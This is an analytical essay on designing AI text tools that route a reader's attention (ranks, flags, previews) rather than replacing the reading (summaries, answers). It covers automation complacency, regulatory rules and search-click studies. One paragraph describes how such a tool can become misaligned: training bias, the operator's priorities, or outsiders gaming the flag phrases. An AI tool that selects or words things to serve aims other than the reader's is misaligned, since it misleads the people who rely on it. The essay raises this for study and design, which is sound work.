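# Designing AI outputs for triage rather than substitution of human reading

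## Routing a reader's attention and replacing the reading

AI tools help people with large collections of text in two ways. Some help a person choose what to read by ordering documents, marking passages, or showing a few words about each item. Others produce a summary or an answer that the person uses in place of the document. Search engines and email filters were helping people choose what to read long before language models existed. Language models have made summaries and answers cheap to produce, so the designer of a tool for an overloaded office can now choose between the two approaches. One argument for leaving the reading to people is that they can then notice the tool's mistakes and remain able to work without it. This argument is plausible, but it depends on several assumptions about readers that may not be true.

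In an invented case, a complaints officer at a housing association, a non-profit landlord, has 10,000 letters from tenants. Of these, 200 report a safety hazard, some only after two pages about something else. Reading them all at three minutes each would take her 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks, which she does not have.

In one letter a tenant complains for two pages about a double charge for March rent. On page three he adds that the boiler flame has turned yellow and that his daughter keeps getting headaches. Both are warning signs of carbon monoxide, though he writes nothing about gas or danger. Software could handle his letter in four ways:

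- It could rank the letter 40th out of 10,000. The officer learns only that she should open it early.
- It could flag the letter, with a red mark beside the boiler sentence on page three.
- It could preview the letter in a line of her inbox: "Rent charge; boiler fault, page 3."
- It could summarise the letter in full. A hundred words tell her that the tenant paid twice, has phoned twice, wants a refund by the end of the month and also has a problem with his boiler. She can write a reply from that without opening the letter. "A problem with his boiler" is accurate, but the yellow flame and the headaches have gone.

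Triage outputs are AI outputs that guide what a person reads, or in what order, and leave the reading to them. Ranks, flags and previews are triage outputs. A flag marks an item, or a place within it, that deserves attention. A preview is a few words that help a person decide whether to open the source, which is the original text, image or recording that the output is about. Full summaries and direct answers to questions such as "How many tenants report a hazard?" are substitute outputs, because people use them in place of the source.

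These definitions depend on what the officer does with the output. If she reads the preview, decides the letter is about rent and sends it to the accounts team without opening it, the preview has substituted for reading the letter, whatever its designer intended.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, already uses two triage tools on correspondence from the public. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, DWP's November 2025 public record of the first, describes software that scans about 25,000 letters and other documents a day. It compiles a daily list of people who may be vulnerable, giving each a theme, such as financial hardship or suicide, and a reference that lets staff call up the scanned original and decide whether to step in. *Urgent Journal Messages*, DWP's October 2025 record of the second, describes software that checks about 2 million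 online messages a month from people claiming Universal Credit, a state benefit. It searches each message for certain words and phrases, combines their weights into a probability that the message is urgent, and flags the message in red if that probability passes a threshold. Case managers can remove a flag or add their own. With both tools, unflagged mail is still handled as usual.

### Indicative and informative abstracts

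Decades earlier, librarians made a similar distinction between indicative summaries, which give a document's topic, and informative summaries, which give its main points. For the tenant's letter, an indicative summary would be "complaint about a rent charge, with remarks on the boiler", and an informative one would be "Tenant paid March rent twice and reports a yellow boiler flame and headaches". Both terms appear in ISO's *Documentation* (1976), an international standard for writing abstracts, and in its American counterpart, NISO's *Guidelines for Abstracts* (1997, reaffirmed 2015).

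Neither standard treats the indicative form as safer. ISO asks for abstracts to be as informative as the document permits, and accepts the indicative form for long or discursive texts such as review papers and whole books. A footnote adds that indicative abstracts cost less to prepare, but warns against confusing economy with quality. Both standards say that an abstract should help readers decide whether they need the whole document, and that it may tell readers with a marginal interest enough to skip it. The same abstract can therefore serve as triage for some readers and as a substitute for others.

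In *Automatic summarising* (1998), the computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones separated a summary's use from its style. She listed five uses: retrieving a source, previewing it, standing in for it, refreshing the memory of it afterwards, and prompting someone to read it. In her scheme, whether a summary is indicative or informative is a matter of style, which should follow from the use. Her example is a service that sends summaries of book reviews to public librarians deciding what to buy. The librarians may not have the reviews to hand, so the summaries have to stand in for them, yet she recommends an indicative style that notes which aspects of the book the reviewer considered and the reviewer's attitude. An indicative summary can therefore substitute for its source, so keeping summaries vague will not by itself turn a substitute tool into a triage tool.

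A questionnaire in *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) still uses her five uses. People see two summaries and say, for each use, which one's format and which one's coverage would help them more. They can therefore prefer one summary as a preview and the other as a replacement for reading.

Sparck Jones also urged researchers to concentrate for the time being on indicative summaries, in settings where the user could go back to the source. Her reason was that software in 1998 could not interpret a text well enough to produce a summary that could replace it. That reason has largely lapsed, since current language models write fluent informative summaries of almost anything, so a case for triage today has to rest on how summaries affect the reader.

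### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), from engineering research on people such as pilots and plant operators, offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It starts from the premise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The model splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out.

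In a hospital, the four stages might be an alarm that draws a nurse's attention to an abnormal reading, software that combines several readings into a diagnosis, a program that recommends a treatment, and an infusion pump that delivers it. The hospital can automate one stage heavily and leave the next to a doctor. Each stage can also be automated to different degrees. Software that helps to choose an action may only list options, act unless somebody vetoes it, or act alone. *Impacts of machine learning on work* applies the same four stages to jobs that consist of processing information, which are similar to the work of the complaints office.

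| Output | Stage the software takes on | What the officer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Acquiring information | Opens the letter, reads three pages, finds the boiler sentence, judges it |
| Flag | Acquiring information, with some analysis | Reads the marked sentence and judges it |
| Preview | Acquiring information if it quotes the letter; analysing if the model words it | Decides whether to open the letter, then reads it |
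| Full summary | Analysing information | Decides what to do, relying on the summary's account |

The flag is a borderline case. To mark the boiler sentence, the software must already have connected a yellow flame and headaches with danger, which is analysis. But the officer sees the tenant's own sentence and can disagree. If the full summary ends with "refer to accounts", the software is also choosing an action, and if it then forwards the letter, it is carrying that action out.

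Ranking can itself be automated to different degrees. A plain sort order keeps all 10,000 letters within reach, but with a cut-off, a score or rank below which items are not read, the software removes some of them from view. Researchers in fields such as aviation and process control have compared how well people perform when different stages of a task are automated, and their results bear on how far the table can be relied on.

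### Errors by the tool and errors by the reader

Prevalence is the share of relevant items in the whole collection, so 200 hazards in 10,000 letters is a prevalence of 2%. If the tool flags 1,000 letters and 160 of them report a hazard, its recall, the share of all relevant items that it finds, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Its precision, the share of selected items that are relevant, is 160 out of 1,000, or 16%. *Definitions of performance measures reported in the studies*, a table of measures for document screening, also lists accuracy, the share of all documents that the tool labels correctly. Accuracy is nearly useless for this officer because a tool that flagged nothing would score 98%.

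Precision falls as hazards become rarer, even if the tool gets no worse. In the example, it wrongly flags 840 of the 9,800 harmless letters, or about 8.6%. If only 20 of the 10,000 letters contained hazards, the same tool would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag about 855 harmless letters. Precision would drop below 2% while recall stayed at 80%.

The invented figures are close to real ones. For its urgent-message flag in 2024, DWP reports recall of 79.7% and precision of 15.3%, so case managers see between six and seven flags for each truly urgent message. DWP considers this normal for a rare outcome. The recall figure is more doubtful, because DWP trained and tested the model on flags from specialist staff, who had marked only messages containing certain key words. DWP acknowledges that other urgent messages may be labelled non-urgent in the data. The tool could therefore miss a message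 like the tenant's, which describes something alarming in mild words, and the miss could be left out of the recall figure. For the vulnerability scanner, DWP describes tests on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters, but publishes no recall or precision.

People using such tools make their own errors, such as automation complacency, which means checking less than they should because the tool is usually right. In the example, 40 hazards remain among the 9,000 unflagged letters, or about one in 225. If the officer read a hundred of those letters, she would probably find no hazards. After doing this a few times, she may reasonably feel that she is wasting her time and stop checking.

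Automation bias means missing something because a tool did not point it out, or following the tool's output against other available evidence. For example, a reader opens a tenant's letter for a rent dispute, skips the sentence about the boiler because the tool did not mark it, and files the letter under rent. Or she sends an engineer to an address the tool flagged, although the letter clearly says the repair is already done. Researchers had typically studied complacency and bias separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed experiments on both and proposed a single explanation based on attention.

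Deskilling is a decline in what people can do without the tool after using it for some time. An officer who has worked from summaries for a year may no longer connect a yellow flame with headaches, or may lose concentration before page three.

A tool of this kind is misaligned when it selects or words things in ways that serve something other than the reader's purpose. Training can cause this, since a model that learned from past officers' choices may put angry letters above quiet ones. The landlord operating the tool can cause it by having letters that threaten legal action moved to the top because those cost money. Outsiders can also cause it, for example if a claims company works out which phrases trigger the flag and puts them into every letter it drafts. All of this can happen without any false sentences. Recall alone does not show whether a tool is misaligned or merely inaccurate, because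 a tool whose misses cluster around a favoured repair contractor can have the same recall as one that misses 40 hazards more or less at random.

### Three premises

The claim for triage is that it carries less risk of misaligned influence and of deskilling than substitution does. It rests on three premises, any of which could fail while the others held:

1. The reader still sees the source, and so catches the tool's errors.
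2. Less of the model's wording reaches the reader.
3. The reader keeps practising.

Seeing the source and catching errors are separate steps, and either can fail. The officer may decide what to do with a letter from its preview alone, read only the marked paragraph, or read all three pages and still accept a wrong label from the tool. Even if she reads carefully, opening only the 1,000 flagged letters means she can correct all 840 false alarms but none of the 40 misses, which are in letters she never opens. DWP's staff have some protection against misses because they still handle the unflagged mail. An officer who cannot get through 10,000 letters has none, and a summary of every letter would at least give her some idea of what each one says. The case for triage has to outweigh this advantage of substitution.

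Triage can expose a reader to more or less model-written text than substitution does, depending on the tools compared. For 10,000 tenants' letters, 15-word previews come to 150,000 words. That is far less than the million words in 100-word summaries of each letter, but far more than a two-page report on the whole pile, which might run to 1,000 words. Even when triage does reduce the amount of model-written text, the reduction can matter little. A ranking contains no wording, yet it determines which tenants she hears from. The single word "vexatious" beside a tenant's name could colour her reading of everything he wrote. If selection and short labels sway readers as much as full summaries do, cutting the word count does not protect them from misaligned influence.

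The premise about practice fails if the tool removes the exercise that maintains a skill. Reading flagged letters trains the officer to judge hazards but not to find them, because the mark has already taken her to the right paragraph. Of the letters she now reads, 16% report a hazard, compared with 2% of unsorted mail, so she may expect hazards too often when she goes back to unsorted mail. Her employer may also treat the time saved as available for other work. If she used to open 60 letters a day and now opens ten, she still reads sources but gets a sixth of the practice.

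## Working out what an output lets the reader skip

Whether those premises hold for a given tool depends largely on what people stop reading once they have it. The product's name is a poor guide. A supplier may sell a "triage assistant" that shows two lines about each letter, from which staff then reply, or a "summariser" whose summaries staff use only to choose which letters to open. A designer will learn more by taking one output and one decision that somebody has to make, and asking three questions:

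1. What does the output say about the content? Cover up the letter and see what the officer could decide from the output alone. If she knows only that a letter is 40th in the list, she can decide when to open it. From "Rent charge; boiler fault, page 3" she can also decide which team should have it.
2. What happens to items the tool does not select? They may keep their place in the queue, move down it, go to a folder that nobody has a duty to open, or receive an automatic reply and close.
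3. What happens if the tool is silent or switched off?

The answer to the second question depends on workload as well as software. If the officer has 75 hours, she can read 1,500 letters. Any letters after those will stay in the queue unread.

If the office comes to treat "no flag" as "no hazard", the missing flag works as an output that summarizes each of the 9,000 unflagged letters, and it is wrong about 40 of them. A separate test is to switch the whole tool off for a week. If the officer goes back to opening letters by date and finds the hazards later, the tool was helping her choose what to read first. If the mail piles up because the landlord cut the team from four people to one when it bought the software, the tool had replaced reading, whatever it displayed.

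An output is triage for a particular decision if the reader still has to open the source to make that decision, unselected items get the treatment they would have had anyway, and losing the tool would only make the work slower. If any condition fails, the designer should write down what the output substitutes for, which may be reading the rest of the letter, the whole letter or the whole pile.

The table applies the procedure to the tenant's letter about the rent and the boiler. A highlight here is a flag on a passage.

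| Output | What it tells the officer | What she can skip | What its silence may suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort order | The letter is 40th | Letters she never reaches | Letters far down are unimportant |
| Score | "Hazard: 0.87" | Letters below whatever number she comes to regard as safe | A low score means no hazard |
| Flag on the letter | It may report a hazard | Unflagged letters | No flag means no hazard |
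| Highlight | Where the hazard is | The other two and a half pages | Unmarked paragraphs are harmless |
| Extracted quotation | The tenant's sentence about the yellow flame | Everything around that sentence | The rest adds nothing |
| Indicative preview | "Rent charge; boiler fault, page 3" | Letters whose topics look routine | A topic not named is not there |
| Informative summary | The charge, the calls, the refund and "a problem with his boiler" | The letter | The tenant never mentioned headaches |
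| Direct answer | "160 tenants report a hazard" | The pile | The other 40 do not exist |

Outputs further down the table generally let the officer skip more, but the order is not strict. A sort order gives almost no information about any letter, yet in an overloaded office it can leave thousands unread. An extracted quotation contains none of the model's wording, but the officer may still read it instead of the letter, and if it stops at the yellow flame she will not learn about the headaches. Previews are the hardest to classify because some readers stop at them, as some people do at the summaries on a search page.

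Real inboxes also show several outputs at once. A low rank, no flag and the preview "rent charge" may each be harmless, but together they give the officer enough to send the letter to accounts without reading it. The questions should therefore be applied to the whole screen.

### The US rule for radiology software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has written a specification of this sort. In 2017 the company Viz.ai asked it to classify ContaCT, software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke and alerts a specialist, and the agency did so in February 2018. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) then added the terms to the federal code as a rule for all software of the type, 21 CFR 892.2080.

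Under the rule, the software analyses a scan and notifies a designated list of clinicians that a time-sensitive image is ready for review. It does not mark, highlight or direct attention to a specific location in the image, and it does not remove cases from the reading queue. Normal care carries on alongside the software and, in the rule's words, "remains the default option for all cases". These limits correspond almost one for one to the three questions. The FDA's *Product Classification* database entry for this device type is stricter about content, allowing the device to provide no information from its analysis beyond triage and notification.

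A complaints tool built to this specification could move the tenant's letter up to 40th place and alert the officer that it was waiting. It could not put a red mark beside the boiler sentence or show a preview naming the boiler. The specification is therefore narrower than the definition of triage outputs used so far, which allows both the mark and the preview.

Software that marks possible lesions while a radiologist interprets an image comes under a separate rule, 21 CFR 892.2070, which states that such software is not for triage. Its maker has to show that radiologists perform better with it. For triage software the evidence concerns speed, and the rule's example is a shorter time before clinicians review the prioritised images. The division is sensible because a mark, unlike an alert, changes how someone looks at a scan, and only a test with readers can show whether that change is for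 the better. A complaints tool that both reorders letters and highlights passages would need both kinds of evidence.

The FDA lists five risks of triage software:

- It may fail to prioritise an image that shows something serious, so that the patient's treatment is late or wrong.
- Its alerts may push back the review of other patients' images.
- A hospital may use it on patients, or with scanners, that it was not designed for.
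- It may break down and give late or incorrect results, or none.
- Clinicians may use an alert as a diagnosis, or as an aid to one.

The delay to other patients is easy to overlook because the person who receives an alert sees only the case that moved up. In the complaints office, if the officer has time for all 10,000 letters at three minutes each and reads the 1,000 flagged ones first, the 160 hazards among them reach her on average 225 hours sooner than they would in random order. The 40 hazards that the tool missed reach her on average 25 hours later. Of the 50 hours she spends on flagged letters, 42 go on false alarms. Reading flagged letters first is worthwhile overall, but it delays help for the tenants whose letters the tool misread. If the tool also removed unflagged letters from the queue, those 40 tenants would wait indefinitely, which is why the ban on removing cases matters so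 much.

The FDA prescribes the same two remedies, testing and labelling, for all five risks. Makers must test on enough cases from important groups, such as patients with related diseases, to estimate how well the software performs for each. The label must describe situations in which the software may fail. These remedies are reasonable defences against missed cases and unsuitable scanners, but they do less about delay, because the time until prioritised images are reviewed can fall while all other patients wait longer. For the risk that clinicians treat an alert as a diagnosis, the label must cover training in appropriate use, but the rule does not expressly require makers to measure whether clinicians follow it.

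### The European exemption for preparatory tasks

The European Union's AI Act starts from the decision that a system feeds into. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that count, in eight areas that include recruitment, public benefits, policing and migration. Article 6(3) then exempts some systems from the list. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. A listed system escapes the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It qualifies by meeting any one of four conditions:

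- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a task preparatory to an assessment.

A tool that sorts complaints about boilers may fall outside Annex III and need no exemption. For a similar office handling visa applications or benefit claims, whether the high-risk duties apply could depend on the exemption.

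The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggest that triage tools will not qualify easily, even though ranking and flagging sound like preparatory tasks. The Commission reads the four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a narrow procedural task, but labelling material "useful" or "less useful" for the human assessment, or scoring or ranking it, is not, because this is likely to affect the assessment more broadly.

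In one of the Commission's examples, a tool for visa files can scan documents, convert them to text, file them in fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates without losing the exemption. It loses the exemption if it ranks documents in a way that evaluates them, hides any of them, labels them by usefulness, or suggests next steps. Software that flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them to the applicant could still qualify, but not if it also flags applicants as doubtful.

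The condition for preparatory tasks is at least as strict. The task must come before the assessment and have very little possible effect on it, as is the case with indexing and searching. A system may supply general background, such as the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim, but once it makes a recommendation or evaluates the particular case, the task is no longer preparatory. An informative summary is harder to classify. It need not recommend anything, but it can determine most of what the official knows about the claimant, and on a narrow reading that looks like material influence.

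The guidelines also say that a provider cannot exempt a system merely by requiring a human to take part, or by splitting it into harmless modules. The Commission would assess the modules as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A listed system that performs profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as health, finances or reliability, is always high-risk. DWP's vulnerability scanner runs in Britain, outside the Act's main territory, but a tool that assigns people themes such as financial hardship would probably count as profiling. Annex III separately lists prioritising first responders for emergency calls as a high-risk use.

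The FDA permits software to prioritise scans, subject to testing, on the understanding that clinicians will read the whole queue, whereas the European Commission is wary of any score or rank that could shape an assessment. The Commission's view seems more realistic for an office that cannot finish its queue, because there the ranking determines whose files are read at all.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must record their reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the record and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

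In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty for systems exempt as narrow or procedural, but PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* reported that negotiators for Parliament and the Council restored it. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. It did not change the four conditions or the profiling exception. The main change for these tools is that the duties for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council said that late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states had made compliance harder than they had expected.

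The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act required the Commission to provide the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish the draft for consultation until 19 May. A provider who relies on the exemption for a ranking tool is taking a legal risk, though a court could still read the exemption more generously.

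### Whether the stage of automation predicts harm

Both regulators treat some kinds of help as riskier than others. Research on the four stages of automation already described offers a way to test this. Ranks and flags belong mainly to the first stage, acquiring information, and summaries to the second, analysing it. If harm rose steadily from stage to stage, flags would be safer than summaries.

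In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them helped write. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when software takes on later stages or acts more independently within a stage. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder.

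The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people performed, counting performance differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from -1, when two rankings are exact opposites, to +1, when they agree completely.

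The average tau was .509 for routine performance, across 16 experiments, and -.337 for performance after the automation failed, across nine. Awareness of what was going on (-.294) and reported workload (-.242) also tended to fall as automation increased, although results for both varied a good deal between experiments. Tau measures how consistently performance moved with automation, not how far it moved.

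"Failure" here meant that the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, which is like switching the complaints tool off for a week. A tool can also fail by leaving one letter unflagged while otherwise working. Other experiments have studied this kind of failure directly. People can easily miss it because nothing on the screen has changed.

The researchers also separately examined six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that select an action. The trade-off was much sharper in these experiments, with a tau of .68 for routine performance and -.90 after failure. They concluded that people are most vulnerable once the software starts choosing for them. The second figure should be treated with caution because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure.

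Even if the boundary is real, it does not separate triage from substitution, because a flag, a preview and an informative summary all fall on the same side of it unless the wording adds an instruction such as "send engineer". The result supports leaving recommended actions out of both kinds of tool more than it supports preferring flags to summaries. The trend across all the experiments gives flags some support, because the researchers found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. But that trend covers all four stages, so it is weak evidence about the step from acquiring information to analysing it.

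In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the pattern applies to complex work. Most of the 18 experiments had students perform laboratory tasks they could learn in a few hours. In the few experiments with other participants, the predicted effects mostly disappeared. Air traffic controllers, for instance, showed no relation between the degree of automation and any of the six measures. An experiment with airline pilots did find better routine performance with more automation, but it did not measure what happened after a failure.

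Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned whether levels of automation are a useful way to describe working systems. They cited a report for the US aviation regulator that described several airlines writing policies around a fixed hierarchy of levels, then abandoning it because pilots select features independently and in many combinations. An inbox that shows a rank, a flag and a preview on the same line is hard to assign to a single level for the same reason.

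Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then ran their own experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. As automation increased, the crews' awareness of the situation improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and performance after failure did not appear.

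Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, and gave five reasons:

- The equipment failed, and the automation did not. A valve in the plant stuck while the software guiding the crews through their procedures kept working.
- The measure of awareness asked which readings were important, when it should have asked what the readings currently were.
- The crews' own ratings did show them feeling more out of touch as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted this.
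- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It had no measure of routine performance to set against performance after failure.

The point about the valve is the most damaging. The equivalent in the complaints office would be to study what happens when a boiler breaks down and the tool correctly flags the letter, where nobody would expect more automation to do harm. But the reply does not answer the original complaint about students and laboratory tasks, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex workplaces is still an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

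The complaints officer differs from the participants on both sides of this dispute. She knows her job better than a student knows a laboratory task, but her work is much simpler than running a reactor, and she mostly works alone, without a crew to notice what she has overlooked. To choose between flags and summaries, her employer would have to compare what she leaves unread when using each, because the stage of automation does not determine which is better for her.

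## Writing and placing previews so that people open the source

The preview is the triage output that the complaints officer is most likely to use in place of the letter. A rank or a flag gives her a reason to open the letter. A preview also gives her some of its contents, which she may decide is enough.

*Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. People judge a document's likely value from nearby cues, such as its title or the text of a link, much as an animal follows a scent to food it cannot see yet. Pirolli and Card call this information scent. Their theory also covers which items people pursue and how they divide their time when information comes in clusters.

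The officer makes this kind of judgement for every letter, because each one takes her three minutes to read. Suppose that one in four letters with "boiler" in the preview reports a hazard, but only one in 200 letters with previews that mention only rent does. She would find a hazard for every 12 minutes she spent on the boiler letters, and for every ten hours she spent on the rent letters. She would sensibly leave the rent letters until last, and in an overloaded office she might never read them. If the tool has previewed the tenant's letter as "rent charge", that sensible choice could leave his letter unread.

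The wording of a preview also affects how much a reader has left to find out. "Boiler, page 3" and "Boiler needs a repair" give her about the same reason to think the letter matters. But after reading the second, she can book an engineer for next month without opening the letter, while the first leaves her wondering what is wrong with the boiler. A designer who wants people to open the source should therefore give them a strong reason to think it matters, but little they can act on.

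Many inboxes preview a message with its opening lines, and this tenant's opening lines are about rent. In *Advantages of query biased summaries in information retrieval* (1998), Tombros and Sanderson compared search results that showed each document's title and first few sentences with results that showed extracts chosen to match the search. People judged relevance faster and more accurately with the query-biased extracts.

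The officer could have a standing query, such as "faults that could injure somebody". If the software can connect a yellow flame with danger, it will take its extract from page three. But the extract leaves out whatever she did not ask about. If the tenant had also written that a neighbour was threatening him, a preview built around faults would omit it.

### When a missing click means success

Someone who searches for a pharmacy's opening hours and sees them on the results page has no reason to click. Search researchers call this good abandonment, a term in use since at least 2009, when Li, Huffman and Tokuda published a paper on it. A missing click can also mean that the person gave up, or stopped too early at an incomplete answer.

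Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*. Trained judges reviewed records and videos of people searching and decided whether each search had succeeded. They counted 1,008 (53.2%) of the 1,895 searches without a click as successes and the rest as failures. They counted 325 (6.5%) of the 5,009 searches with a click as failures. The researchers deliberately included many sessions that were hard to interpret, so these are not the rates for ordinary searching.

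Other behaviour helps only a little. People may spend a long time on a results page because they are reading an answer or because they cannot find one. Hwang and colleagues trained software to predict the judges' decisions from a combination of signs, including time on the page, scrolling and whether the person rephrased the search. For searches without a click, its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

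Clicks can also mislead a company about whether a change improves its product. In one of the group's tests of a new ranking, clicks went up while predicted good abandonment went down. A team that watched only clicks would have counted the new ranking as a clear gain.

Some of the complaints office's failures also leave no trace in anybody's behaviour. An officer who sends the tenant's letter to accounts because of its preview does not hesitate, scroll back or look for the letter again, so a record of her actions would look like good abandonment. A person searching has a question in mind and may notice that an answer does not fit it, but the officer never asked about headaches, so she has nothing to compare the preview with.

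She doesn't need to open every letter. A preview is enough to send a letter in Welsh to a colleague who reads Welsh, or to spot a second copy of a letter she has already answered, but it is not enough to close a complaint. The office needs to settle which decisions staff may make from a preview alone before it can judge whether leaving a letter unopened counts as a success.

### What Google's AI Overviews did to clicks

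Lists of headlines and links can send readers to the source. When Google News became unavailable in Spain in 2014, visits to Spanish publishers fell. Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers that usually appear above the ordinary search results, also link to their sources, but they often already give people what they were looking for.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a field experiment with 1,065 people in the United States between 7 January and 10 February 2026. Participants installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 396 of them to ordinary Google Search and 374 to a version in which the extension removed every AI overview and moved the other results up. They sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. More than 95% of people in the first two groups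 noticed no change or were unsure whether anything had changed.

Revised results in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) show that overviews, when they appeared, reduced organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to other websites) by 39.8% and increased searches without a click by 34.5%. The April draft put the fall in organic clicks at 38%. According to PPC Land's report on the June revision, people made 0.37 organic clicks per search with an overview and 0.62 when the extension hid it, and 73% of searches with an overview ended without a click, compared with 54% of those without one.

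Two checks support the conclusion that the overviews caused the difference. The groups clicked at similar rates on searches where Google offered no overview and the extension had nothing to remove. They also searched about equally often, so people with overviews did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more. The effect was clear for searches seeking information, which made up 71% of the total. For searches to reach a particular website or buy something, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero, but they had fewer of those searches.

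Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Hiding an overview there raised clicks by 88%, while hiding one lower down made no measurable difference. Google chose the positions, so the experiment does not prove that position was the cause. But position is a plausible explanation, because people clicked at fairly similar rates on both kinds of search when overviews were hidden. The April draft reports that, with overviews hidden, people averaged 0.60 clicks on searches where the overview would have been at the top and 0.69 where it would have been lower. With overviews showing, the figures were 0.32 and 0.68.

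People with and without overviews gave Google almost identical ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert visits from publishers without measurably improving the search experience. That is a fair reading, but participants rated Google as a whole, and overviews appeared in only about 41% of searches, so a modest benefit on some searches might not have changed anyone's overall rating.

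People in the groups with and without overviews stayed about as long on the sites they opened, and were about as likely to go back or to leave within ten seconds. This suggests that the extra visits in the group without overviews were not mostly wasted, because wasted visits should have been shorter. People with overviews stopped earlier, but Agarwal and Sen did not test whether people found correct answers, so the results don't show whether that was too early. Measuring the effects of summaries on learning would take separate experiments.

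AI Mode seems to lead to even fewer visits, with 0.36 clicks per search compared with 0.53 in ordinary search. But many people removed the extension or found a way round it, so those who remained may be unusual.

### Links that few people follow

Few readers check the sources of AI answers, although people often defend these answers by saying that readers can. In an article on their findings, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks, and they suggest making source links much more prominent.

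*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed browsing data that the Pew Research Center collected from 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

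Pew's data cannot show that overviews caused these differences, because Google did not assign overviews at random. It produced them more often for longer searches and for questions. Somebody who asks how long to boil an egg may want one fact and leave once they have it, with or without an overview. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of each search and for differences between people, but they could not adjust for what each person wanted. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the searches took place, so some may have differed from what people saw.

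In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, as reported in their April draft, the group without overviews averaged 0.61 clicks on searches that would have produced an overview and 0.66 on other searches. Since the two kinds of search attracted similar numbers of clicks without overviews, the overviews may well have caused most of the gap in Pew's data.

If the complaints tool gives the officer enough text to act on, that text is an answer rather than a preview, and adding a link such as "see page 3" will seldom get her to open the page.

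### Whether the preview or the source comes first

Whether people see an AI summary before or after its source also affects what they think of the source's subject. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 278 people and four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first read the seller's description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. After each step, they used five-point scales to rate the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The researchers varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative, so they sometimes conflicted.

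Wang and colleagues conclude that the source people saw first anchored their judgement, and that only the reviews could overcome that first influence. Their estimates imply that a summary moved people's opinion of a product in the summary's direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews moved opinion by a similar amount whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

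By the same estimates, a negative summary placed first lowered opinions by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only about 0.3. The difference may be partly because the sellers' descriptions had already made people think well of the products. Even so, it gives a complaints office a reason to keep words such as "vexatious" out of a preview.

Participants seemed to underestimate the summary's influence. It moved them more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6%. The comparison is imperfect because people can know that something influenced them and still think it unhelpful. Still, it suggests that asking staff whether a preview sways them is a poor way to find out.

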